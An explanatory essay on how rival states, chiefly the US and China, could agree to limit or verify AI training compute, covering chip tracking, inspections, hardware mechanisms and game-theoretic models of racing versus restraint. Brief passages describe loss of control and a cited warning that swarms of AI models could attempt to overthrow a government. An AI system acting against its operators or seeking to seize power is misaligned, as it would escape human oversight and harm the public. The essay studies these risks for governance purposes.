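# What countries must agree on before they can jointly limit or monitor AI computing power

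## What would a compute agreement control, and why does it need consent first?

A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence by controlling the chips it runs on. Researchers use the word *compute* both for those chips and for the processing power they supply. No such agreement exists. What exists is a set of drafts and design studies by research institutes and campaigners. The most detailed puts the United States and China at its centre, because those two countries lead the field. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals specific enough to show how anyone would enforce them. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI work.)

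These documents cover the engineering in much more depth than the reasons two rivals would sign. The two are connected, because what a government must believe before it agrees depends on what it would give up and whom it would let into its buildings.

### Training and inference

Developers train a modern AI model by passing enormous quantities of text, images or other data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. Engineers measure the computation used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

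AI models have reliably improved as developers trained them with more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. It estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months.

Most draft agreements target training because training a leading model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can then run on a handful. A government can plausibly monitor every site with 10,000 chips, but hardly every site with eight. Copies are also hard to control, because the weights of even the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows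 how to prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model is gone.

Added up over millions of users, inference still uses a huge number of chips. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. A data centre running at full capacity is therefore not evidence of forbidden training, and somebody has to find out what the chips are doing.

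### Why chips

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute partly because the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, are harder to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skill is hard to measure, and people have rights of privacy and association that a licensing office cannot override. Chips are easier to govern because they are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five reasons to focus on compute: it is necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated.

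The claim that compute is "necessary" means that nobody can build a leading model without a great deal of it. Compute is "detectable" because the data centres that house it are large and give off heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, for instance, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that outsiders estimate has the computing power of 81,000 H100s (the H100 is a chip by the American firm Nvidia that researchers use as a yardstick). They based the estimate on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and knowledge of the available chips. Compute is "excludable" because whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, and a chip busy with one job can't do another at the same time. It is "quantifiable" because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

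Production of advanced AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic wafers for the leading American designs and packages the finished chips, while three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the specialised memory. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72% of compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

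All of this applies better to chips leaving a factory than to chips already sold. The same page gives an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute China had. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a worldwide stock of 20.2 million leading AI chips. Open research has traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but a catalogue of the largest data centres gives the location of only 15%. Much of the rest could probably be traced with effort, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, at least for anyone without an intelligence agency.

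### How a pause would work

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) begins with a training threshold, a limit on the number of operations (FLOP) used to train one model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and exempt smaller runs from both. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the proposed limit is lower than the amount used to train models that were already in public use when the paper was written. Other drafts set the ban as high as 10²⁷.

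A threshold is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the parties would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into declared data centres that inspectors can enter.

Inside a data centre, inspectors have to tell training from inference. They would have cameras, as well as meters on the power and network cables, and could rerun a sample of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours a rather blunt method, which is to wire the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text answers but not the constant exchange of updates in a big training run. If no method gives enough confidence, the operator powers the chips down and inspectors check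 that they stay off.

New chips need a documented path from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a declared data centre, and any factory that the parties cannot track has to stop producing them. This is the easier part of the problem because production is concentrated in TSMC and its few suppliers.

The agreement would also limit research, a measure even its drafters dislike. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a limit on hardware alone would become slightly less effective every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict work on more capable general-purpose AI and on methods that defeat the monitoring, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

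Each government would do all this at home and then have to convince the other that it had. MIRI's *Summary* explains that, under the draft, a training run above the lower threshold needs approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either country can request an inspection at short notice, and both continue to use their own intelligence services to monitor compliance. The draft relies throughout on this checking of one state by another, which is called verification.

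Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They judge the last to be the weak point. How weak it is depends on the threshold, as a rough calculation shows. The number of operations in a training run equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of around 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose training achieves 40% of that.

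| Hidden H100s | What an outsider could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Almost nothing | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9–10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, visible by satellite | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very hard to conceal | 7 hours | 9–10 months |

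A single open study suggests that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but only when the owner isn't trying to hide them. If the ban were set at 10²⁴, a cluster a tenth of that size could break it in a month. At 10²⁷, a cheat who wants a result within a year would need close to 100,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out. The higher threshold is far easier to police, but it also allows much more powerful models.

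### Monitoring, locked chips, or a halt

Proposals differ in how much they would have the hardware do. Many rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to a chip that report or restrict what the chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two ways of using one family of these mechanisms, in which a small security processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing.

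In a monitoring-based agreement, states agree on rules, and their chips supply proof that the states are complying but do not prevent violations. Each state keeps to the deal because it knows that if it stops complying or providing proof, the others will retaliate and probably abandon the rules too.

In a chip-enforced agreement, the rules are built into the chips. For example, the chips would not carry out a training run above the threshold unless the model had passed certain safety checks, and nobody could change the rules without cryptographic signatures from all or most of the parties. A state that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new, unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) sketch a "pause button" that combines such tools, including built-in caps on FLOP and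 chips that need a licence to keep working, with chip tracking and export law.

Aarne and Petrie conclude, with some hesitation, that monitoring makes a sturdier deal than locked chips, though one would expect the opposite. Their reason is breakout, a party's return to forbidden development. Under monitoring, a state that catches its rival breaking out can restart its own programme the same day, so the cheat gains little. Under locked chips, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the locks can move ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. This shortens the victim's response window, the time it has to act before the cheat's gain becomes decisive. If a few hours of rule-breaking were enough to win outright, monitoring would be too slow and locks would be safer. Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025, and their comparison depends on that judgment. Many rules are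 also hard to write into a chip, since the harm in a computation often lies in what somebody does with the result.

MIRI's proposal, a full halt, differs mainly in what it forbids. Existing models would keep running, but nobody would train a more capable general-purpose one until the danger had passed, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. At the mild end, the UN board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and data centres check for the notification before renting out the chips. A state that joined this system would give up some secrecy, whereas one that joined a halt would give up the next generation of the technology and, if it was ahead, its lead as well.

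Much of the hardware isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by feasibility and finds that the ready ones mostly serve monitoring and administration. The ones a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip, proof of what a training run contained and remote off-switches, are still in research and development. Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed about whether rival states could ever rely on such devices, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Scher and Thiergart reply that human inspectors can often stand in for missing technology if states let them in. That is probably right, but it means that the less states can verify through the chips, the more access each government has to grant to the other's officials.

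### Why restraint needs a partner

A state that stops alone accepts all the disadvantages of stopping but removes only part of the danger, because a developer elsewhere could still build a catastrophic system. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but had no means of holding back everyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The state that is behind has even less reason to stop first. Two governments could both prefer a joint pause to a race and still race, because each thinks the other might.

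A serious objection is that the leader might not need the follower's consent. Scher and Thiergart grant that if export controls and tight security preserved America's lead, Washington could regulate its own companies without fear of being overtaken, at least for a while. The hardware gap lends this some support, since Epoch AI expects the Chinese firm Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But American controls were already in place when the six-month estimate was made, and the smuggling figures show how many chips have got past them. Denying a rival chips also doesn't show a government what the rival is doing with the chips it has. Satellites can find a big data centre, but to learn what the machines inside are computing, somebody has to enter the building or install a device that both sides trust. A nuclear-armed rival would have to give permission for either.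 Washington and Moscow gave each other such permission under the START treaties on nuclear arms, as Barnett notes, even though they trusted each other very little.

Strong verification can ease a government's worry that the other side will cheat, but it doesn't supply a reason to want the rule. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might help bring about an agreement, as it has in the past. However, a government that sees AI chiefly as a source of growth and military strength has no reason to give it up, even with perfect proof that the other country is doing the same. Aarne and Petrie, who would like to see their own technology adopted, concede that a scheme like theirs is unlikely unless major governments become convinced that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

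### Four kinds of precondition

What has to be in place before rivals sign falls under four headings.

First, each government has to believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that this is likely enough to matter. The catastrophe could be loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them, or it could be war, terrorism or economic upheaval. It is an open question whether rivals must fear the same thing. Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control, but they expect that some states would support a halt for quite different reasons.

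A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still have no interest in restraint. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, yet he runs a company that builds it. Scher and colleagues report that his reason is that the race would go on without him. A government can reason the same way. To want joint restraint, it has to expect a better outcome from it than from racing, given its chance of winning and what it would lose if its rival won.

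A government also needs assurance that its rival is complying, which verification is meant to provide. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will each suspect the other of hiding chips. The checks can be imperfect as long as they reveal a breakout while the other side can still respond.

Finally, governments need to be able to act in time. If a government became convinced tomorrow, most of the chip mechanisms would still be unfinished, the location of many of the world's chips would be unknown, and very few people would be trained to inspect a data centre. It might also be too late because somebody had already trained the model that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

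These conditions affect one another. Barnett thinks world leaders would refuse intrusive inspections today but might accept them if they saw no other way to avoid a race to catastrophe, so stronger belief makes assurance easier to get. Capacity is slower to change than belief. A frightening accident might change a government's mind in a week, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the verification methods they studied need years of development.

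## How much danger must each government see before restraint pays?

In an appendix to their study of secure chips, Aarne and Petrie give a short formula for when an agreement is worth more to a government than a race. It combines the danger the government sees in racing, the value it puts on winning, and its chance of winning if it cheats first. They admit the formula is crude, but it gives a figure for how much danger a government must see before it prefers an agreement, and readers can check which other beliefs would lower that figure.

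### The formula

Two states have signed an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. If both keep it, the outcome is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the agreement too, and the two race. The race may end in a catastrophe that ruins both. If it doesn't, one state wins and dominates the other. Winning is worth W, which is more than 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0.

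Two probabilities complete the model. P is the chance, in the government's own estimation, that a race would end in catastrophe. The other, q, is the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe. A cheat collects W only if both things go its way, so it can expect W × (1 − P) × q. Keeping the agreement pays if

1 > W(1 − P)q,

which is the same as

P > 1 − 1/(Wq).

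Verification affects q. If inspectors spot a violation within days, the odds stay close to even and q is near 0.5, but if the victim has little time to respond, q is closer to 1. Nobody knows how many months of head start would raise q from 0.5 to 0.75.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for W. A state content with its present position would put W near 1. A state that valued territory and resources in strict proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, depending on how much of the world it expected to hold anyway. For P they use at least 10%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie go higher because that answer already allows for the possibility that countries coordinate and probably leaves out wars fought over AI. With these values, the agreement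 holds as long as q stays below 0.74. The 10% figure is a defensible guess about the danger, but P in the formula is the probability a government believes, which may have little connection to researchers' survey answers.

The table shows the figure that P has to exceed for other combinations.

| Value of winning (W) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 11% | 26% | 33% |
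| 2 | 0 | 17% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 44% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 73% | 78% | 80% |

Take the column for q = 0.75. A government that values victory at 1.5 keeps the agreement if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 11%. If it values victory at 2, it needs 33%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them. By this formula such officials need not be confused about the risk. They may simply put a high value on winning. (An accident that raised P could raise W too, if it showed how powerful the technology was.)

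The zeros in the top row matter most for a compute agreement. With W = 1.5 and q no higher than 2/3, a government does better by keeping the agreement even if it thinks AI will never cause a catastrophe. Cheating brings at least a one-in-three chance of total defeat, for a prize worth only 1.5 times what it already has. Good verification can therefore replace belief in the danger, but only while the prize is modest. At W = 3, even with instant detection, a government must see a 33% chance of catastrophe before it does better by keeping the agreement.

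Aarne and Petrie's appendix wrongly states that once P exceeds 1/W, cooperation is stable whatever the value of q. The hardest case is q = 1, where the cheat is certain to win if the world survives. Cooperation is then stable only if 1 > W(1 − P), so P has to exceed 1 − 1/W, the threshold in the last column of the table. The two thresholds are equal only at W = 2. At W = 1.5 the published threshold is 67% when 33% is enough, which is a harmless error. At W = 3 the published threshold is 33%, but the correct one is 67%. A government with W = 3, P = 40% and q = 90% would expect 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62 from cheating, more than the 1 it would get from cooperating, so it would cheat even though the agreement is stable under the published rule. Their worked examples use the correct inequality, so the error doesn't affect their main conclusion.

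### Whose belief decides?

So far, the formula has been applied to two states already in the agreement. A government deciding whether to join can use the same formula, with q now standing for its chance of winning an open race from its current position. The two states will have different values of q because one is ahead.

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the follower 20%, with W = 1.5. The leader can expect 1.5 × 0.8 × (1 − P) from racing, which is less than the 1 it would get from restraint only if P is above about 17%. The follower can expect at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 from racing, so it gains by joining even if it thinks AI is safe. The weaker side's chance of winning is never above one half, so it gains by joining whenever W is below 2, even if it sees no risk of catastrophe. In this model, whether there is an agreement therefore depends on the leader's belief in the danger.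 If the United States is ahead, Washington would have to be convinced of the danger to have good reason to sign, even though Beijing could have good reason to sign without being convinced.

These numbers may also understate how hard the leader is to convince. Aarne and Petrie note that a state almost sure of winning could give up part of its lead to make its own systems safer. A government that reasons this way will see less danger in the race as its lead grows.

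The follower could try to win the leader's consent by offering concessions. At P = 5%, racing is worth 1.14 to the leader and about 0.29 to the follower. If the concessions raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.15, both would be better off than in a race, provided the follower gave up less than 0.7. *The IAEA Solution* models a trade in which the leader makes the offer, sharing technical discoveries if the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, that pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

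*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result about whose belief matters. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The paper holds that chance fixed and varies how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win.

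Roussel and colleagues model two well-informed enemies in a winner-takes-all contest. If the leader again has an 80% chance of winning, the follower can raise its own chance from 20% to 53% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader gains much less by racing while the follower pauses, since its chance rises only from 80% to 95%. By their formulas, the leader will match a pause if it thinks catastrophe would be even 0.04 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower will do so only if it thinks catastrophe would be more than 3.1 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call it Subversion when the leader pauses out of fear and the follower races to overtake it.

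The two models differ over what the follower gets from restraint. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement preserves the balance of power and is worth 1 to each side. A jump to 53% wouldn't tempt the follower, because 1.5 × 0.53 is less than 1. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause only slows the contest and the leader remains the likely winner, so the follower's share of the pause is worth 0.2. Which government's belief about the danger is decisive therefore depends on the agreement's terms. The leader would need convincing if a halt let the follower catch up to a common ceiling. If the agreement preserved the leader's advantage, the follower would need either a strong fear of catastrophe or some compensation.

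Other work on followers is mixed. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simplified race respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position, and found that falling behind led them to develop less safely. People playing a game are weak evidence about governments, but the result counts against assuming that whoever is behind will be glad to stop.

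### If defeat is survivable

Aarne and Petrie treat defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, and concede that this is unrealistic. Most states would rather be ruled by other people than have AI destroy them.

Suppose losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0. The expected payoff from cheating becomes (1 − P)[Wq + 0.5(1 − q)]. With W = 1.5 and q = 0.75, the probability of catastrophe a government must see before restraint pays rises from 11% to 20%. For the leader with an 80% chance of winning, it rises from 17% to 23%. The effect on verification is more serious. Before, a government with no fear of catastrophe would keep the agreement as long as q was 2/3 or less. That limit drops to 1/2, so if cheating first brings any advantage, the government must also see some danger in the race. Inspections can therefore replace belief in the danger only if governments dread losing.

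One can also make the correction by leaving defeat at 0 and putting catastrophe at −1, so that a government regards catastrophe as twice as great a loss as defeat. The 11% threshold then falls to about 6%. Aarne and Petrie mention only the change that makes cheating more tempting, but both changes are consistent with preferring defeat to extinction. Which one applies depends on whether a government has come to think defeat more bearable or catastrophe worse.

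The formula also assumes that the agreement removes the danger entirely, but a third country or a hidden project might carry on. If a 5% chance of catastrophe remained even with both sides complying, keeping the agreement would be worth 0.95, and the 11% threshold would rise to 16%. A government therefore needs to believe both that AI is dangerous and that the agreement makes the world safer.

### The stag hunt

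People who think an agreement is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains this structure but rejects the comparison. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the comparison as a central tenet of the case for racing and also disputes it.

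Aarne and Petrie's formula can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a more hopeful game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each values the stag more than a hare, so neither wants to leave while the other stays. But a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after a hare too, or he will end up with nothing.

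The table shows what one government can expect with W = 1.5 and q = 0.75, at three levels of perceived danger.

| What happens | P = 5% | P = 20% | P = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It cheats first | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Both race from the start | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| The rival cheats first | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

At 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a government whose rival keeps the agreement gets 1.07 by cheating and only 1 by keeping it too. At 20% and 50%, the game is a stag hunt, so a government that trusts its rival should keep the agreement. But in every column, a government that expects its rival to cheat should race, because racing from the start is better than being cheated. Seeing the danger therefore makes an agreement possible but not certain.

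The payoffs determine how confident each government must be that its rival will keep the agreement. At P = 20%, a government that keeps the agreement gains 0.1 compared with cheating if the rival keeps it too (1 against 0.9) and loses 0.3 if the rival cheats (0.3 against 0.6). It should therefore keep the agreement only if it is at least 75% sure the rival will. At P = 50%, the required confidence drops to 30%. Better verification also lowers the required confidence. If q falls from 0.75 to 0.6 while P stays at 20%, the required confidence is again 30%.

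A government convinced of the danger also has to consider what its rival believes. Suppose Washington puts P at 50% and Beijing puts it at 5%, and each would have a 75% chance of winning if it cheated first. Washington would prefer to keep the agreement, but Beijing would do better by breaking it. If Washington knows this, it should race too, however great it thinks the danger is.

In this model no level of fear makes it sensible to hold back alone, because P is the same whether one state races or both do. In other models, one side's restraint can reduce the danger. One is the stag hunt that Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world. For two equal sides in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas imply that mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable if catastrophe would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does.

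Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three ranges in a game that runs over time. They write about two profit-seeking firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends all profits. A firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's.

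When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because each does better when both race than when both slow down. At medium risk, they can settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety. Both firms prefer keeping pace with safety, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows down until its rival draws level, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. At high risk, all-out racing by both firms is no longer stable, because either would gain by slowing down for a while even if the other kept going. Faster progress in safety research also makes joint restraint easier to sustain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the RAND Corporation,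 extends a model of the race and similarly concludes that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

Verification gives each side information about the other. Formal work on technology races shows that more information can make a race safer or more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Enmity measures how bad a team considers a rival's success, with 1 meaning as bad as a disaster.

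With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners when they are weak, so a reckless winner emerges only if both are weak. Teams that know both capabilities cut corners whenever the two are close, which happens more often. Armstrong and colleagues call this a curse of too much information, but they found that open information can be safer than private if the teams dislike each other less and skill counts for little. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 67% with open information and 78% with private.

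In that model the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, which made the exception much larger. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners, and openness then helps by showing weak states that they are too far behind to bother. Open information is riskier only in highly decisive races, where small leads settle the outcome. For one set of values with strong enmity, it becomes riskier at roughly the point where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44.

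Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik openly showed the Americans that a close rival had got ahead, and they hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. One case for each combination of gap and secrecy can illustrate the mechanism but can't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. If AI follows the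 same course, openness between close rivals will become more dangerous as the race nears its end.

These teams and states cannot sign agreements, which limits how far the results apply to negotiations. Inside an agreement, information about compliance lowers q, which makes cheating less attractive. But inspectors may also learn how capable the other side is. If an agreement between near-equals broke down, both would enter the race knowing how close they were, which is when states in a decisive race cut the most corners. This is a reason to prefer inspection methods that reveal little beyond whether a rival is complying.

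Secrecy about progress can also undermine restraint. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's models only some time after they are built. At medium risk, joint restraint survives only if that delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before its rival reacts. At high risk, both restraint and racing can persist however long the delay is.

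Fast monitoring can't fully replace trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each fear the other may never stop, whatever happens. Each firm can stop at the same time as its rival or wait for proof that the rival has stopped. Faster monitoring makes waiting more attractive, so it can prevent firms from stopping together when they otherwise would have. In the paper's example, with about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, simultaneous stopping works as long as news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If news travels faster than that, each firm prefers to wait for the other and both race to disaster. The outcome improves again only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units. An agreement might avoid this problem by having both sides power down in small matched steps.

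If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 5%, monitoring cannot save the two firms, however fast it is. The threshold is this low because disaster comes quickly in the example. With a milder danger, the firms would need more trust. One obvious basis for a government's trust would be signs that its rival also fears the race.

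## What must governments agree about the danger, and how could they come to agree?

Such signs are hard to interpret because two governments can both call AI dangerous and mean different things. An official who worries about terrorists getting help from a chatbot wants different rules from one who worries about machines that nobody can switch off. A shared threat assessment is more specific. It means that rival governments agree on how AI could cause catastrophe and how likely that is, and that each knows the others agree. That knowledge matters because, as in the stag hunt, a government that fears the race but thinks its rival doesn't still does better by racing.

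### Five beliefs

The judgement breaks down into at least five beliefs, and a government can hold some of them without the rest.

First, a government has to believe that a catastrophe would strike both sides. If the damage from a runaway AI system stayed in the country that built it, the other country would have little reason to help prevent it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that AI failures can cross national borders. This is probably the easiest of the five points to accept.

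It is harder to accept that building the systems is dangerous in itself, regardless of how people use them. A government that fears only misuse can control access to the systems without limiting what its companies build. Barnett argues for stopping development earlier, at training. The models he wants to prevent include some that could not do great harm themselves but could speed up AI research, or that somebody could modify into something more dangerous.

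A government must also think that superintelligence would be dangerous no matter who builds it first. Many officials could accept that it would be dangerous in a rival's hands but still trust their own engineers to manage it, and so see the danger as a reason to build it faster.

Governments must also agree on when the danger could arrive. A catastrophe expected in 2060 might justify a register of chips, but hardly a halt today. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, warned in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built the technology as fast and as easily as they could. A government that believed this would want a pause now.

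Finally, a limit on training needs a number, so the parties have to agree roughly where the danger begins. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found training thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Other drafts go up to 10²⁷. These thresholds don't all trigger the same rules, but the highest is a million times the lowest. The amount of compute needed to reach a dangerous capability also falls as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow rate, or in seven months at the fast rate.

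A pause needs much more of this than monitoring does.

| Belief | Monitoring regime | Pause that rests on fear of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe would strike both sides | A weak form will do: accidents and attacks cross borders | Needed |
| Building the systems is itself dangerous | Not needed | Needed, or states would control access instead |
| The danger doesn't depend on who wins | Not needed | Needed, above all by the leader |
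| The danger is near | Not needed if monitoring is cheap | Needed |
| Roughly where it begins | Only for deciding what to report, where a mistake costs paperwork | Needed, unless the limit is low enough to satisfy everyone |

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued in his Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that cooperation doesn't require agreement about superintelligence or AI escaping human control. Neither the US nor China wants criminals to get hacking tools or an autonomous system to set off a crisis by accident. Those shared concerns are enough for them to agree on a hotline, a duty to report serious incidents and perhaps common testing methods.

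Limited agreement about the danger may not be enough for governments to accept inspectors in data centres. Barnett thinks monitoring for almost any purpose needs largely the same machinery as a halt, which suggests that states could build it while they agree on little and use it for stricter limits later. But he also says comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful to governments that will settle for much lower assurance. A government content with liability law and company safety reports has no obvious need for a rival's inspectors.

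MIRI's draft shows how governments might agree to a pause without agreeing on where the danger begins. Its limit is so low that nearly anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous at some point would put that point higher. As a result, states would also give up a good deal of AI that is probably harmless.

### Can states sign for different reasons?

Governments can probably agree to a halt even if they disagree about the danger. In the previous section's example, a follower with a 20% chance of winning gained from an agreement even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. Suppose the leader, with its 80% chance and W still at 1.5, puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Racing is then worth 0.84 to it, and keeping an agreement is worth 1. Both want the halt, but for different reasons, as is common among parties to ordinary contracts. The leader fears losing control of AI and the follower fears losing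 the race, so neither has to persuade the other about the danger.

The trouble starts when somebody proposes relaxing the rules. Suppose safety researchers find a method that cuts the leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 5%. Racing is now worth 1.14 to the leader, so it wants to resume. The follower never worried about catastrophe and would still probably lose the race, so it has a strong motive to find fault with the research.

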